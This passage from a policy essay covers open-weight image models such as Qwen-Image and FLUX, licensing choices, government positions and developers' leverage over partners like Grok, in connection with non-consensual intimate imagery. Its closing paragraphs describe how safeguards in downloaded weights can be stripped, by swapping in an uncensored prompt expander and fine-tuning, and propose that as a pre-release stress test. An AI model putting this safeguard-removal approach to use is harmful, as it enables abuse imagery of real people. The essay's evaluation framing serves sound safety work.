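| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | yes | research |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro | October 2026 | none announced | – |

The original Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, listed it as a 54 GB download. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* presented its successor as a free alternative for large companies that didn't want to depend on Google's service. When Alibaba offered version 2.0 only through its cloud and Qwen Chat, most users still expected it to release the weights later, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint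 slides*.

*Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that commercial users of version 2.1 need a separate licence from Qwen. On 11 October, Alibaba put the Pro and Turbo versions on its paid platform but published only Turbo's weights. According to *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026), the announcement promotes the paid service as a way for users to avoid running the model themselves.

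Alibaba doesn't appear to have publicly explained why it releases some weights and withholds others, or to have mentioned misuse as a reason. It seems to be following a commercial strategy of giving away a small model to attract developers and selling access to a better one. This can incidentally limit abuse, because the strongest model is available only through a service. But a company that withholds weights to make money may release them when its strategy changes, even if the safeguards haven't improved.

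### What governments have said

The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided against them for the time being. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. After weighing marginal risks against benefits, the agency recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor developments and remain ready to act if the risks grew. It recognised sexual abuse imagery as a harm, but it was responding to an executive order on large general-purpose models and threats such as biological weapons, so a 5.6-billion-parameter image generator was not the report's main subject.

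President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the standard in business and research abroad. Neither document settles what an image developer should do about NCII. Developers can still be required to test and filter their models under a national policy that encourages open weights, as Arkansas's law on reasonable safeguards suggests.

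The European Union and Britain also have no general ban on publishing weights, despite their new laws on nudification tools. All three governments leave the release decision to the developer. But in Europe and some American states, a developer that publishes a model with almost no safeguards now takes a legal risk that Stability AI didn't face in 2022.

### When the customer is a chat assistant

A model's developer has much more influence over a company that wants to put the model in an assistant than over a person running it on their own graphics card, but how much depends on the licence. When xAI added FLUX.1 to Grok in 2024, it could have used any of three versions. Black Forest Labs could have stopped supplying [pro], which had closed weights. It could have refused xAI the commercial licence required for [dev], or attached conditions to it. xAI could have used [schnell], which was released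 under Apache 2.0, without asking permission.

The two companies announced a collaboration, so Black Forest Labs probably had some say over Grok, whichever version it was. It now has more reason to use such influence. According to Move the Needle, the company names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms that build on its models. A bad decision by a partner of that size could affect millions of people within days.

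A useful contract would cover the partner's product as well as the model. Requiring filters wouldn't have been enough for Grok in December 2025, when the new danger came from public replies and a button that let anyone edit a stranger's photo. (Grok was using xAI's own model by then, so no supplier could have intervened.) A developer could require notice before a partner adds photo uploads or public posting, ask for figures on blocked requests, and keep the right to suspend the service. But it may struggle to impose these terms, because the partners that most need restraining may also pay it the most.

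A non-commercial licence seems a better default than Apache 2.0 for a strong editing model. Hobbyists and researchers can still download the model, and the developer can refuse to license it for an assistant with poor safeguards. However, small companies have to ask permission, and some will choose a rival's model instead.

This influence doesn't reach a private user who connects the weights to a language model that never refuses. The decision to publish should therefore depend on how the model behaves in that setting, without filters. The documentation for FLUX 3 Image Klein recommends a tool that expands short prompts into detailed ones. A developer could train such a tool to soften abusive requests, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's thinking mode, but anyone who downloads the weights can replace it. A realistic test before release would pair the image model with an uncensored prompt expander,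 add a day of fine-tuning on lawful stand-ins for the forbidden content, and compare the result with what people can already download.
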